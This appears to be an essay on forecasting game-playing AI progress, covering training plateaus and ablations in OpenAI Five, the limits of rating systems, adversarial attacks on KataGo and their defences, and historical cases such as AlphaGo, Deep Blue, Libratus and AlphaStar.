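Instead of waiting to see whether a plateau ends, developers can run a scaling test, which repeats the training at a larger size with the same method. If the larger version passes the plateau, the method had not reached its ceiling. A negative result is weaker evidence, because settings that suit a small system may not suit a large one. Many scaling tests also measure only the speed of learning. Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much game data in each training step let a system reach a given early level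 about 2.5 times sooner. They did not retune the learning rate for each amount of data, so the true benefit could be larger. The result is little help in predicting where either system would have stopped improving.

Restarting from random parameters tests whether the problem lies in the history of one run. Rerun was a very convincing test of this kind, because the new system clearly beat the old one with much less training. But it took almost two months, and OpenAI ran it only after the matches were over. If a new run stalls at the same level as the old one, a ceiling becomes more likely, but a single restart can also fail by bad luck. In the experiment on hero pools, the system with only five heroes should have had the easiest task, yet it did very badly for its first 4,000 versions. The researchers suspected that this run had been unstable but did not investigate. Several restarts that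 all stopped at about the same level would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling than one, though few developers can afford them for a large system.

A new run can also run into a problem that the old one avoided. When the team reproduced OpenAI Five's training, the heroes' rating fell as they began to use an item called Divine Rapier. A hero who dies drops the item, and an opponent can pick it up. The original run encountered it only after team spirit, the setting for how much heroes share rewards, had reached its maximum. The researchers suspect that this protected that run, because shared rewards change less when the item passes from one hero to another.

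The team found the cause with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. When the team repeated the training without Divine Rapier, the rating kept rising. When an ablation like this works, it is the most informative of the three tests, because it identifies the obstacle and shows that it can be removed. Another ablation varied how often the system learned from the same piece of game data. The rating passed 150 when each piece was used about once, but seemed to settle below 75 when each was used about six times. Someone who saw only the second curve could easily have mistaken that level for the limit of self-play in Dota 2.

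Ablations are limited because developers have to guess what to change, and an unsuccessful guess doesn't rule out the other explanations. Developers also usually run ablations on short, cheap training runs, and a part that makes no difference in the first week may matter in the sixth month. Ablations are still useful for checking what a team believes about its own successes. At one stage OpenAI's heroes kept moving as a group of five, which brought quick rewards but left resources elsewhere on the map to the opponents. The developers thought the system was stuck in this habit, so they assigned heroes to different parts of the map during training and penalised them for leaving. When they later trained a system without these assignments, it learned about as well.

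## When the rating itself misleads

Almost everything we know about OpenAI Five's plateaus and recoveries comes from one rating curve. OpenAI measured it carefully, but a rating can still mispredict who would beat whom.

### How OpenAI rated a system in training

Professionals could not test every new version of OpenAI Five, so OpenAI rated the system automatically. Berner and colleagues describe a pool of 83 reference agents, most of them saved versions of OpenAI Five itself. These agents played many games against one another, and the TrueSkill algorithm turned the results into ratings. Random play rates 0 on this scale. A hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions, OG, rated 254.

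A separate group of computers then rated the system during training:

1. They downloaded the latest version and started it at the previous version's rating.
2. The new version played reference agents within about 10 points of its own rating. It could expect to win between 15% and 85% of these games, so each result was informative.
3. After each game, the algorithm adjusted the new version's rating and left the reference agent's unchanged.
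4. After 750 games, the computers recorded the rating and moved on to the newest version. This took about two hours.

Sampling error over 750 games is about one TrueSkill point either way, by the author's calculation. Training runs with identical settings typically differed by about two points, so sampling error was a minor problem. A more serious problem is that nearly all the opponents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, so the curve shows how well each version played against its predecessors. The scale also combines many comparisons between versions with similar ratings. A version rated 250 did not play one rated 150 as part of its rating, so the 100-point gap between them relies on the assumption that the smaller gaps in between add up.

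Equal gains in rating may not take equal amounts of learning either. Berner and colleagues suspect that the rating climbed to 200 so quickly because learning to beat bad players consistently is easy.

### Old versions in a new game

Dota 2 changed several times during the ten months of training, but two agents can only play each other on the same version of the game. For the published curve, OpenAI ran every agent on the final version, updating the older agents' code so that they could run. The older agents' parameters still came from training on earlier versions.

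Suppose two agents are equally strong, each on the version of the game it trained on. If the older agent wins only 40% of their games on the newest version because parts of it are unfamiliar, the curve will show a gain of about 2.5 TrueSkill points, even though neither agent is stronger on its own version.

Berner and colleagues believe this effect contributed to the bend in their curve at around 600 petaflop/s-days, but they do not estimate by how much. At that point, a major game update arrived and the network took over decisions about buying back dead heroes. A reader who didn't know about these changes could easily take the bend for a sudden acceleration in learning. To separate this effect from faster learning, the team could have let agents from just before and just after the changes play each other under both sets of rules.

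### Three players with the same rating

Even with fixed rules, one number per player may not be enough to predict who beats whom. Three agents could be related like rock, paper and scissors, with A always beating B, B always beating C, and C always beating A. After an equal number of games between each pair, every agent has won half its games, so Elo gives all three the same rating.

| Game | Elo's forecast for the first player | Actual win rate |
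|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 100% |
| B against C | 50% | 100% |
| C against A | 50% | 100% |

When three players' results are non-transitive, so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, their ratings are correct as averages but useless for predicting any game between them. More games won't help, because no set of three ratings can represent that cycle.

In such a case the rating also depends on which opponents are in the pool. If a researcher tests A against three copies of B and one of C, all with the same fixed rating, A wins 75% of its games and is rated about 190 Elo points above them. Against one copy of B and three of C, it is rated about 190 points below them.

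A system trained by self-play can cycle through strategies without improving overall, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so a developer who compares only neighbouring versions will see what looks like steady progress. Training OpenAI Five partly against its older versions gave some protection against this, as did rating it against a reference pool that covered its whole history. Neither measure would reveal a weakness shared by all the versions.

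### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles matter more at some levels of skill than at others. They picture all the ways of playing a game as a spinning top. Height stands for overall strength, and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in circles at that strength. The top is narrow at the upper end because there are few ways to play almost perfectly, and narrow at the bottom because losing to everybody takes consistently bad moves. In between, many styles are about equally good overall, and each does well against some and badly against others.

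The mathematical part of the paper shows that enormous cycles exist. If each player can pass n bits of information to the other through its moves before the game is decided, the players can identify themselves in code and then play out any result assigned to their pairing. Any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies is therefore possible, including a single cycle through all of them. In noughts and crosses, n is 5.58, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, n is at least 1,000, and in ten minutes of Dota 2 or StarCraft it is at least 36,000.

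No sensible player would use these strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the proof does not show where cycles occur among real players. For that they rely on experiments with nine games, in which they found the spinning-top shape.

A half-trained system is usually somewhere in the wide middle. If the picture is right, its result against one opponent is a poor guide to its result against another of the same strength, and it may lose because its style happens to match up badly with its opponent's. This may be one reason OpenAI Five lost to several non-professional teams soon after winning the August 2018 Benchmark, though the switch to a single courier is another. Early versions relied on large fights, so a weaker team that avoided them could have been harder to beat than a stronger team that joined them. The best remedy is to test such a system against several opponents with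 different styles.

Variety also matters in training. A developer can keep a collection of strategies and add a new one only if it beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, this leads to steady improvement if the collection has at least as many strategies as exist at the skill level of its weakest member. Intermediate skill levels contain the most strategies, so a system needs the most varied opponents there.

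### Looking for weaknesses

A rating averages over the opponents a system happens to meet, while exploitability depends on the worst possible one. Exploitability is how much better the best counter-strategy does against the system than it could against perfect play. An agent that always plays rock wins half its decided games against random opponents but loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper. In a fair game, perfect play guarantees at least an even result, so if an opponent beats a system 97% of the time, the system's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. It could be higher, because a better counter-strategy may exist. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only for small games.

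A weakness that few opponents know about barely changes a system's average results. If a system beats ordinary opponents 99% of the time, and one opponent in a hundred knows a trick that beats it in 97% of games, its overall win rate falls only to 98%.

OpenAI Five Arena let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in April 2019, partly to test whether anyone could exploit the system consistently. The system won 99.4% of the 7,257 games. Its 42 losses were to 29 of the 3,193 teams, so 13 of them were to teams that had already beaten it. If the losses had fallen at random among teams that played equally often, we would expect less than one such repeat. The teams that won repeatedly may have found a weakness, but they may also have been very strong or have played far more games than most, and we can't tell which from the totals. Players also had only four days to look for weaknesses.

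### Beating KataGo without playing well

Researchers searched much harder for weaknesses in Go programs. Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network solely to beat the program KataGo. The network began with random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early checkpoints and moving to stronger ones as it improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The researchers therefore needed a copy of KataGo they could run, but the network they trained had no access to KataGo's parameters.

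The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. This tactic looks like it exploits a technicality of computer Go's scoring rules, and a simple patch stopped it completely. The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program, which produced an attacker that lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

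This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. A visit is roughly one position examined in the search, and at that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

Amateurs beat this same attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats even professionals, so the results form a circle. If amateurs are, say, 2,000 points below KataGo, the Elo formula gives the attacker less than one chance in 100,000 of beating KataGo.

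Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the spinning top, which predicts few cycles among very strong players. Alternatively, KataGo may be lower on the top than its results suggest, since a nearly perfect player wouldn't lose to such a weak opponent. Either way, a player with a very high rating against ordinary opponents can still be part of a large cycle.

A Go expert among the researchers studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it daily, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, so a system can have a blind spot for years without affecting its results.

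### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games began from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win a game in 50 when KataGo used even a little search. After more training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against later KataGo networks and two further defences. For one defence, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network, in case that type was the cause of the weakness.

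| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, network of May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
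| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences in place, attacks took more compute, and some stopped working when the defender searched further. But every defended system still lost to some new attacker, usually through a ring of a slightly different shape that a human would have handled easily. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way of finding attacks might eventually make a full defence possible.

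Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the system may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. Sahni made much the same argument about OpenAI Five. The argument can be correct even when the system becomes far stronger than any human in normal play, as KataGo did.

More recent work gives no sign that the problem is solved. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among KataGo's imperfections but did not retest them. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play agents in small card games and several other settings did not recover with longer training when an attacker removed some of their available moves. Real opponents can't do this, so the result is only indirect evidence about Go.

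### What a two-stone handicap measures

When one side always wins, match results give only a minimum for the gap in strength. If a champion lost 100 even games in a row to a program, the 95% interval would show only that the program was at least 570 Elo points ahead. The Go champion Shin Jin-seo said before his July 2026 match with KataGo that an even game was currently impossible to win. A handicap makes the result uncertain again, so the games can be used to estimate the gap.

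International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* put the value of Shin's two-stone head start at about 18.5 points and his initial chance of winning at 99%. The 99% applies to a game between two players of KataGo's strength. Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program with two stones in practice, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reported that KataGo had often beaten professionals who received three or four.

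Shin lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. KataGo recovered all of its 18.5-point deficit in the first game, about 14 points in the second and seven in the third. These margins measure the gap more finely than the 2–1 score, but they are still rough, because a player who is ahead may give up points for safety, and Shin remarked that KataGo did not take desperate risks when it was behind.

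A handicap game also tests how well a player protects a lead. In the second game Shin played a known sequence of 53 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？* reports that he found it painful to give up his usual style for the match. The conditions mattered too, because KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

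The match also shows that the human players against whom AI is measured have themselves improved. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult for a human. Shin said that he had become world number one by studying KataGo, and the 53-move sequence belongs to a family of openings that AlphaGo popularized. In the newspaper column *신진서의 승전보 다시 읽기*, 김 (2026) notes that some people called the result a planned victory because of the handicap, but concludes that humans have clearly narrowed the gap.

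Professionals have very probably become stronger, but it is unclear whether they have gained on the programs, since KataGo also improved over those years and nobody had played the same match earlier. General human progress hardly matters for a forecast covering a few months, like those made about OpenAI Five in August 2018. It matters more over a decade, especially when professionals can study the program every day.

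### Three meanings of eventual strength

The expert who beat a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap was a far weaker player than Shin, who needed two handicap stones to narrowly win a series against KataGo. The networks and settings probably differed, but not by enough to explain this reversal. A system's eventual strength can therefore mean its average results, its results against the best player, or its results against someone who looks for its weaknesses.

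OpenAI Five's losses in Vancouver were nearly irrelevant to judging its average results. Its opponents there were among the best teams in the world, and a system can lose to all of them while beating almost everyone else. Repeated ratings against a broad, fixed pool of opponents are much better evidence, as long as the rules stay the same.

Losses to top teams are better evidence of whether a system will beat the champions, because they at least measure how far the system is from that level. But when the system's skill is middling, that gap may depend on the opponent's style, so a forecaster needs results against several strong teams, on more than one date.

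Resistance to a determined opponent is the hardest kind of strength to predict from early games. When a system loses to an opponent that is better all round, the loss reveals little about its blind spots. Repeated losses to one trick reveal more, but the trick may stop working as the system trains. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early KataGo checkpoint worked poorly against later ones, and that the attack on the final network did not work well against the early one. Training had removed some weaknesses and left or created others. A developer would have to search for weaknesses again in each new version, even one with a clean record against ordinary opponents. OpenAI Five never faced an opponent trained to beat its final version, so its resistance to one is largely unknown, despite its win over OG and its four days in the Arena.

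## How often beatable systems went on to win

OpenAI Five is one of several game-playing systems that lost to strong humans and later beat players of the same standard. A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because people mostly remember an early defeat when a famous win followed it. The individual cases are more useful, because for some of them we know what experts predicted after the first games, what the developers then changed, and how long they took.

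### AlphaGo's five months

The best-documented predictions concern AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in October 2015 became the first to beat a professional Go player without a handicap on the full-sized board. Its opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) lists ten games over five days. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0, but won only 3–2 in the five informal games, which allowed about 30 seconds per move. Fan and DeepMind had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

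Fan may have done better in the informal games because they were faster, but the difference could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.44). AlphaGo's eight wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate from 44% to 97%.

DeepMind kept the match secret until late January 2016, when it published the formal games. By then it had challenged Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, to five games in March. Professionals who studied the published games gave AlphaGo a 5–10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. If those odds were right and the games independent, AlphaGo had less than a 1% chance of winning at least three of the five.

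The professionals had good reasons to doubt that AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol. Manning, who refereed the games against Fan Hui, reports in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little in return in the third game, which Fan then lost through a serious blunder. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the games for Manning, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but doubted that it could play the world's best. Kierulf, drawing on professional reviews, concluded in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* that AlphaGo looked ahead very well but sometimes followed standard patterns where they did not fit. He expected Lee Sedol to avoid many of Fan's mistakes.

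This was probably about right as a judgement of the October version. *Human vs Machine*, a CNRS News article from just before the match, reports that DeepMind's own engineers accepted that version would have lost to Lee. But Lee played the March version and lost 4–1.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published the following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that played Fan at 3,144 and the version that played Lee at 3,739. By the Elo formula, the later version would win about 97% of games between the two.

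If Lee would have won 90–95% of his games against the October version, as the professionals estimated, he was about 380 to 510 points stronger than it, which puts his rating between roughly 3,530 and 3,660. The March version should then have beaten him in 62–77% of games, or three or four out of five. The professionals' estimate and the measured improvement together therefore give a good forecast of the actual result. The calculation is rough, because most of the results behind these ratings came from programs playing one another at five seconds a move, and Lee had two hours a game.

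### What outsiders could have known about the improvement

Kierulf expected DeepMind to spend the five months training AlphaGo on more positions, and to use more computing power in the match. He also pointed out that DeepMind had chosen both the opponent and the date. He still predicted that Lee would lose a game or two but win the match, partly because he saw no quick way to correct AlphaGo's misjudgements of particular positions. He reasoned that one more example would hardly change a network that had learned from 30 million.

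AlphaGo improved between its October and March versions partly through a better training method and partly through scale, so DeepMind didn't need to correct its weaknesses one at a time. The October version's value network, which estimates who is winning, had learned from games that AlphaGo's move-choosing network played against itself without any search. Silver and colleagues explain that the March version's value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including search, and that the team repeated this step several times. The networks were also larger and trained for longer, and new chips ran them faster during play.

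The January paper contained some clues that AlphaGo could improve quickly. Silver and colleagues reported that small gains in predicting expert moves brought large gains in playing strength. They also reported that training took about three weeks for the network that imitated human moves, a day for improving it through self-play, and a week for the value network. At that speed, DeepMind could have repeated the process four or five times before the match.

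A few people did allow for rapid improvement. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Hajin Lee gave each side a 50% chance after hearing more about the program. Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the draughts program Chinook, would have bet on Lee Sedol in March but thought AlphaGo could beat the top players "within a year or two". Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud noted in CNRS News that only DeepMind could test the new version, so the company's optimistic prediction might prove reliable.

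Even DeepMind was unsure. Chris Maddison, who had worked on AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that internal tests had made the team confident, but that it had last tested the program against a human in October. The public had results from only one date, which is not enough to estimate how fast AlphaGo was improving.

### Deep Blue, after a longer wait

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him in May 1997. It won the first game of the 1996 match but lost three of the other five and drew two, so Kasparov won 4–2. Between the matches, IBM redesigned its chess chips, roughly doubled the machine's speed and worked with grandmasters to improve how it evaluated positions. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

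Those scores are weak evidence of improvement. Leaving out the draws, Deep Blue went from one win in four games to two in three, and by Fisher's test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. The engineering changes are a better reason to think the second machine was stronger. IBM retired it after the match, so we don't know how it would have done over a longer series. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore dates computers overtaking humans to 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest any human had reached, rather than to 1997.

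The fifteen-month figure also depends on when we start counting. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, lost both games of a short match against Kasparov in 1989. According to Schaeffer, computers began beating grandmasters regularly that same year, eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A forecaster who applied that interval to AlphaGo's 2015 win over Fan would have expected AlphaGo to beat the best players in 2023.

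Deep Blue's developers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand and made it stronger with faster hardware and more engineering, so it was also not a learning system in the sense that AlphaGo was. Its win shows that a team can recover from a clear defeat, but we can learn little from it about the progress curves of systems that train themselves.

### From Claudico to Libratus

Poker adds hidden cards and a lot of luck. In spring 2015, Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, about nine chips a hand in a game where the larger compulsory bet was 100. The organisers called this a statistical tie because luck could have produced a lead of that size.

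Twenty months later, in January 2017, the same research group tested Libratus against four professionals, two of whom had also faced Claudico. Libratus won 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands, nearly 15 a hand. A lead that large over so many hands is very unlikely to be luck. Betting sites had made Libratus a clear underdog, much as the Go professionals had expected AlphaGo to lose.

Libratus was a new program. Both programs worked out a general strategy in advance by playing against themselves, but Libratus used several times as much computation. It also recalculated its strategy during the later rounds of each hand to account for its opponents' exact bets. Every night during the match, it worked out better answers to the bet sizes the professionals had been using to look for weaknesses. This removed much of the advantage that humans normally gain by studying a program that doesn't change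 during a match.

A 2015 prediction that Claudico would eventually beat top professionals would have been wrong, because its developers replaced it, but the group itself succeeded in under two years.

### AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, but did it beat a champion?

DeepMind's StarCraft II system had won ten private games against professionals before one of them, MaNa, beat a briefly trained prototype live in January 2019. Agents of this kind had passed 7,000 points on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, well above the company's estimate for MaNa. DeepMind clearly couldn't tell from that rating how the prototype would do against a professional looking for a way to beat it.

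DeepMind then trained new agents for 44 days, limited how quickly they could act, and taught them all three of the game's races instead of one. It also trained "exploiters", agents whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main ones. The new agents played anonymously on the public ladder, and in October 2019, nine months after the defeat, DeepMind announced that they had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with every race. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* reported that this placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked human players.

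Grandmaster rank is still some way below world champion level. The best of the three agents, which played Protoss, had a ladder rating of about 6,300. That is lower than the prototype's internal rating, though the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. Garisto (2019) quotes Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, who called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft system so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not met.

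A few days later AlphaStar apparently did beat a champion, in casual games at BlizzCon, the publisher's annual convention. In a forum thread that franzji (2019) started, another user cited tweets by the professional player TLO for a 4–1 win over Serral, the 2018 world champion. A third user added that Serral could not use his own equipment or keyboard settings, a serious handicap in a game that demands hundreds of actions a minute. Serral also lost his title at the same event, in the semi-final.

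AlphaStar never beat a reigning champion in a formal match, and DeepMind did not arrange a championship match to test whether it could. The games against Serral are some evidence that it could compete at that level, but they were few, informal and on unfamiliar equipment. Users in the same thread who had watched its ladder games thought it kept falling into the same traps. Whether AlphaStar counts as a beatable system that went on to win therefore depends on which opponents we think it needed to beat.

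### Two quicker recoveries

The table adds two cases in which the developers recovered within weeks or days.

| System and game | Early loss | Next test | Time between | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess | Feb 1996: 2–4 against Kasparov | May 1997: won 3½–2½ | 15 months | Faster chips, more chess knowledge |
| Claudico, then Libratus, poker | May 2015: behind after 80,000 hands | Jan 2017: ahead after 120,000 hands | 20 months | New program, more computing |
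| AlphaGo, Go | Oct 2015: lost two informal games to Fan Hui | Mar 2016: beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 5 months | Better training games, larger networks |
| JueWu-SL, Honor of Kings | 9 Nov 2018: lost two games to top-ranked amateurs | 15–16 Nov 2018: won four | 6 days | Extra training on one situation |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Jan 2019: lost a live game to MaNa | Oct 2019: Grandmaster announced | 9 months | Longer training, exploiters |
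| Gran Turismo Sophy, car racing | 2 Jul 2021: 70–86 on points | 21 Oct 2021: won 104–52 | 16 weeks | Larger network, new rewards and practice opponents |

Gran Turismo Sophy is a self-taught driving system that Sony AI built for the racing game Gran Turismo. In two events sixteen weeks apart, four copies of it raced four of the world's best players, and each side scored points for its finishing positions. At the first event, in July, Sophy was already faster than the humans when it drove alone, but it lost when other cars were on the track. That gave Sony a specific problem to work on, and at the second event Sophy scored twice as many points as the humans.

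JueWu-SL, an early Tencent system for the team game Honor of Kings, learned by imitating good human players, without self-play. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports ten games between the system and some of the best players in Sichuan province. The system won the first four games and lost the next two, in which the humans opened by invading the area where its heroes collect resources. The researchers then trained it further on fights in that area, taken from their records of human games, and it won the remaining four.

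An unchanged system could easily have produced a record of four wins, two losses and four wins, but Ye and colleagues also observed that the system now coped with the invasion. It had not learned to do this before, and a small amount of the right training was enough to teach it. In December it won one live game against a semi-professional team that included two former professionals. A later Tencent system, which used self-play, won 40 of 42 games against professional teams, so the amateurs' two wins were very weak evidence of how strong an Honor of Kings program could become.

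### Projects that lost and did not come back

IBM's Project Debater is a well-known example of a beatable system that did not go on to win. In February 2019 it argued for government preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion university debater, before an audience in San Francisco. Support for subsidies fell from 79% of the audience before the debate to 62% afterwards, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won by changing more minds. IBM staged no rematch. It published a description of the system in 2021 and used parts of the technology in its business products.

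IBM never tested a much-improved version of Project Debater against a champion, so the defeat does not show that the system had reached its limit. But more computing alone would not have given it useful practice. A Go program can practice by playing millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won, whereas in 2019 nobody had an equally reliable automatic judge of a debate.

Older games provide more examples:

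- **Chess.** In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, from Northwestern University, and in 1984 he beat Cray Blitz 4–0. Neither program ever beat him in a match. Deep Thought, from a different team, did so in 1989.
- **Shogi.** In 2007 Bonanza, which had learned to judge positions from professional games, lost to Akira Watanabe, one of the leading title-holders. It never won a return match. Ponanza, a program by another developer who had borrowed Bonanza's approach, beat a reigning champion ten years later.
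- **StarCraft.** In 2017 the professional Song Byung-gu beat four programs, including one from Facebook, at an event in Seoul. None of them became known for beating a top professional afterwards.

In chess and shogi, the teams that lost in public did not recover, and other teams' programs eventually won. People still tend to remember both games as successes for AI.

The draughts program Chinook is hard to classify because it was a complete success if the test is strength, but not if the test is beating the champion Marion Tinsley. Chinook lost their 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch, the first six games were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because he was ill. The title passed to Chinook, although it had never beaten him in a match. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play leads to a draw, and Chinook has been unbeatable since.

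Fuego, a Go program, is another mixed case. In 2009 it beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on the small nine-by-nine board. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) took the win as a sign that a computer might yet become a Go champion. A computer later did, but Fuego still played at amateur level on the full board. In a tournament that DeepMind ran in 2015, AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against Fuego and four other programs.

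### Why the list gives no success rate

All six systems in the table did better in their next test. They are far from a random sample of projects that had suffered an early loss, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such projects recover. Even if they were a random sample, the exact interval for that share would run from 54% to 100%.

Early losses are more likely to be on record if the system later won. The two JueWu-SL defeats are public because they appear in a paper about a system that went on to win. If the fix had failed, Tencent might never have published the games. Similarly, few people outside poker would remember Claudico if its successor, Libratus, had not won.

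Selective reporting can make the success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose 100 projects lose to strong humans and 20 of them later win. If we hear about nine in ten of those that win but only one in ten of the others, our list contains 18 successes and eight failures, which gives an apparent success rate of 69% instead of the true 20%. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so we can't correct for them.

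Developers decide when to stage a match and whether to hold another. A team whose system has stopped improving can choose not to ask for a rematch, leaving one public loss and no second result. IBM's decision not to hold another debate could mean that the system had stalled, that the company had other priorities, or that it already had the publicity it wanted.

The list also leaves out hundreds of weak programs, because a program normally has to be quite strong before a champion agrees to play it or a company pays for the event. Projects that lose to a champion in public are therefore more likely to succeed than beatable programs in general, even apart from any bias in which ones people remember.

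Counting is also difficult because the total depends on whether Claudico and Libratus are one project or two, whether Deep Blue's history starts in 1989 or 1996, and whether reaching Grandmaster rank is a win for AlphaStar. Strict criteria could leave only Deep Blue and Gran Turismo Sophy as clear cases of the same system losing to top players and then beating them. With looser criteria, the count could also include all the chess programs that contributed ideas to Deep Blue.

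The cases aren't independent, either. AlphaGo and AlphaStar came from the same company and shared several researchers, and nearly all the winners had a rich sponsor. We may learn from their record what well-funded teams can do when they keep going, but we learn much less about a small group that can afford only one training run.

The cases in the table still disprove the claim that a system that loses to experts cannot overtake them within a year or two. The time between tests in these cases ranged from days to years, even among projects that succeeded.

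### Decades for a field, months for a project

Whole fields of research have taken far longer than the projects in the table. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI progress, estimated how long programs took to cross the range of human ability in three games.

| Game | Start | End | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, superhuman | about 49 years |
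| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, high professional | about 21 years |

These dates are approximate. The starting point for chess comes from a graph in a 1999 book that gives no source for its figures. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early Go programs, because few of them played rated games against people. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Its table gives the end point as "superhuman", but in the text Korzekwa claims only a high professional level, which fits AlphaStar's record better.

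Grace's end date for Go also assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but three games were too few to prove that it was better. She therefore uses a later version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version would have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, the later one should beat him more than half the time. The assumption doesn't always hold, as superhuman Go programs have since lost to opponents that amateurs can beat, but the margin here is so large that the conclusion is probably safe.

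Game programs have improved at very different speeds. According to AI Impacts, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year. AlphaGo gained nearly 600 points in five months, more than thirty times that pace. Silver and colleagues report that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and, after 36 hours of training, overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Go programmers had taken more than thirty years to cover the same range.

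The decades in the table include the time it took to invent the methods and to build computers fast enough to run them. Once both exist, a training run can pass through the whole human range in days or weeks. Forecasters who assume such a run will progress at the field's average speed will greatly underestimate it. If a field still lacks a working method, using the speed of a training run to predict its progress will lead to a large overestimate.

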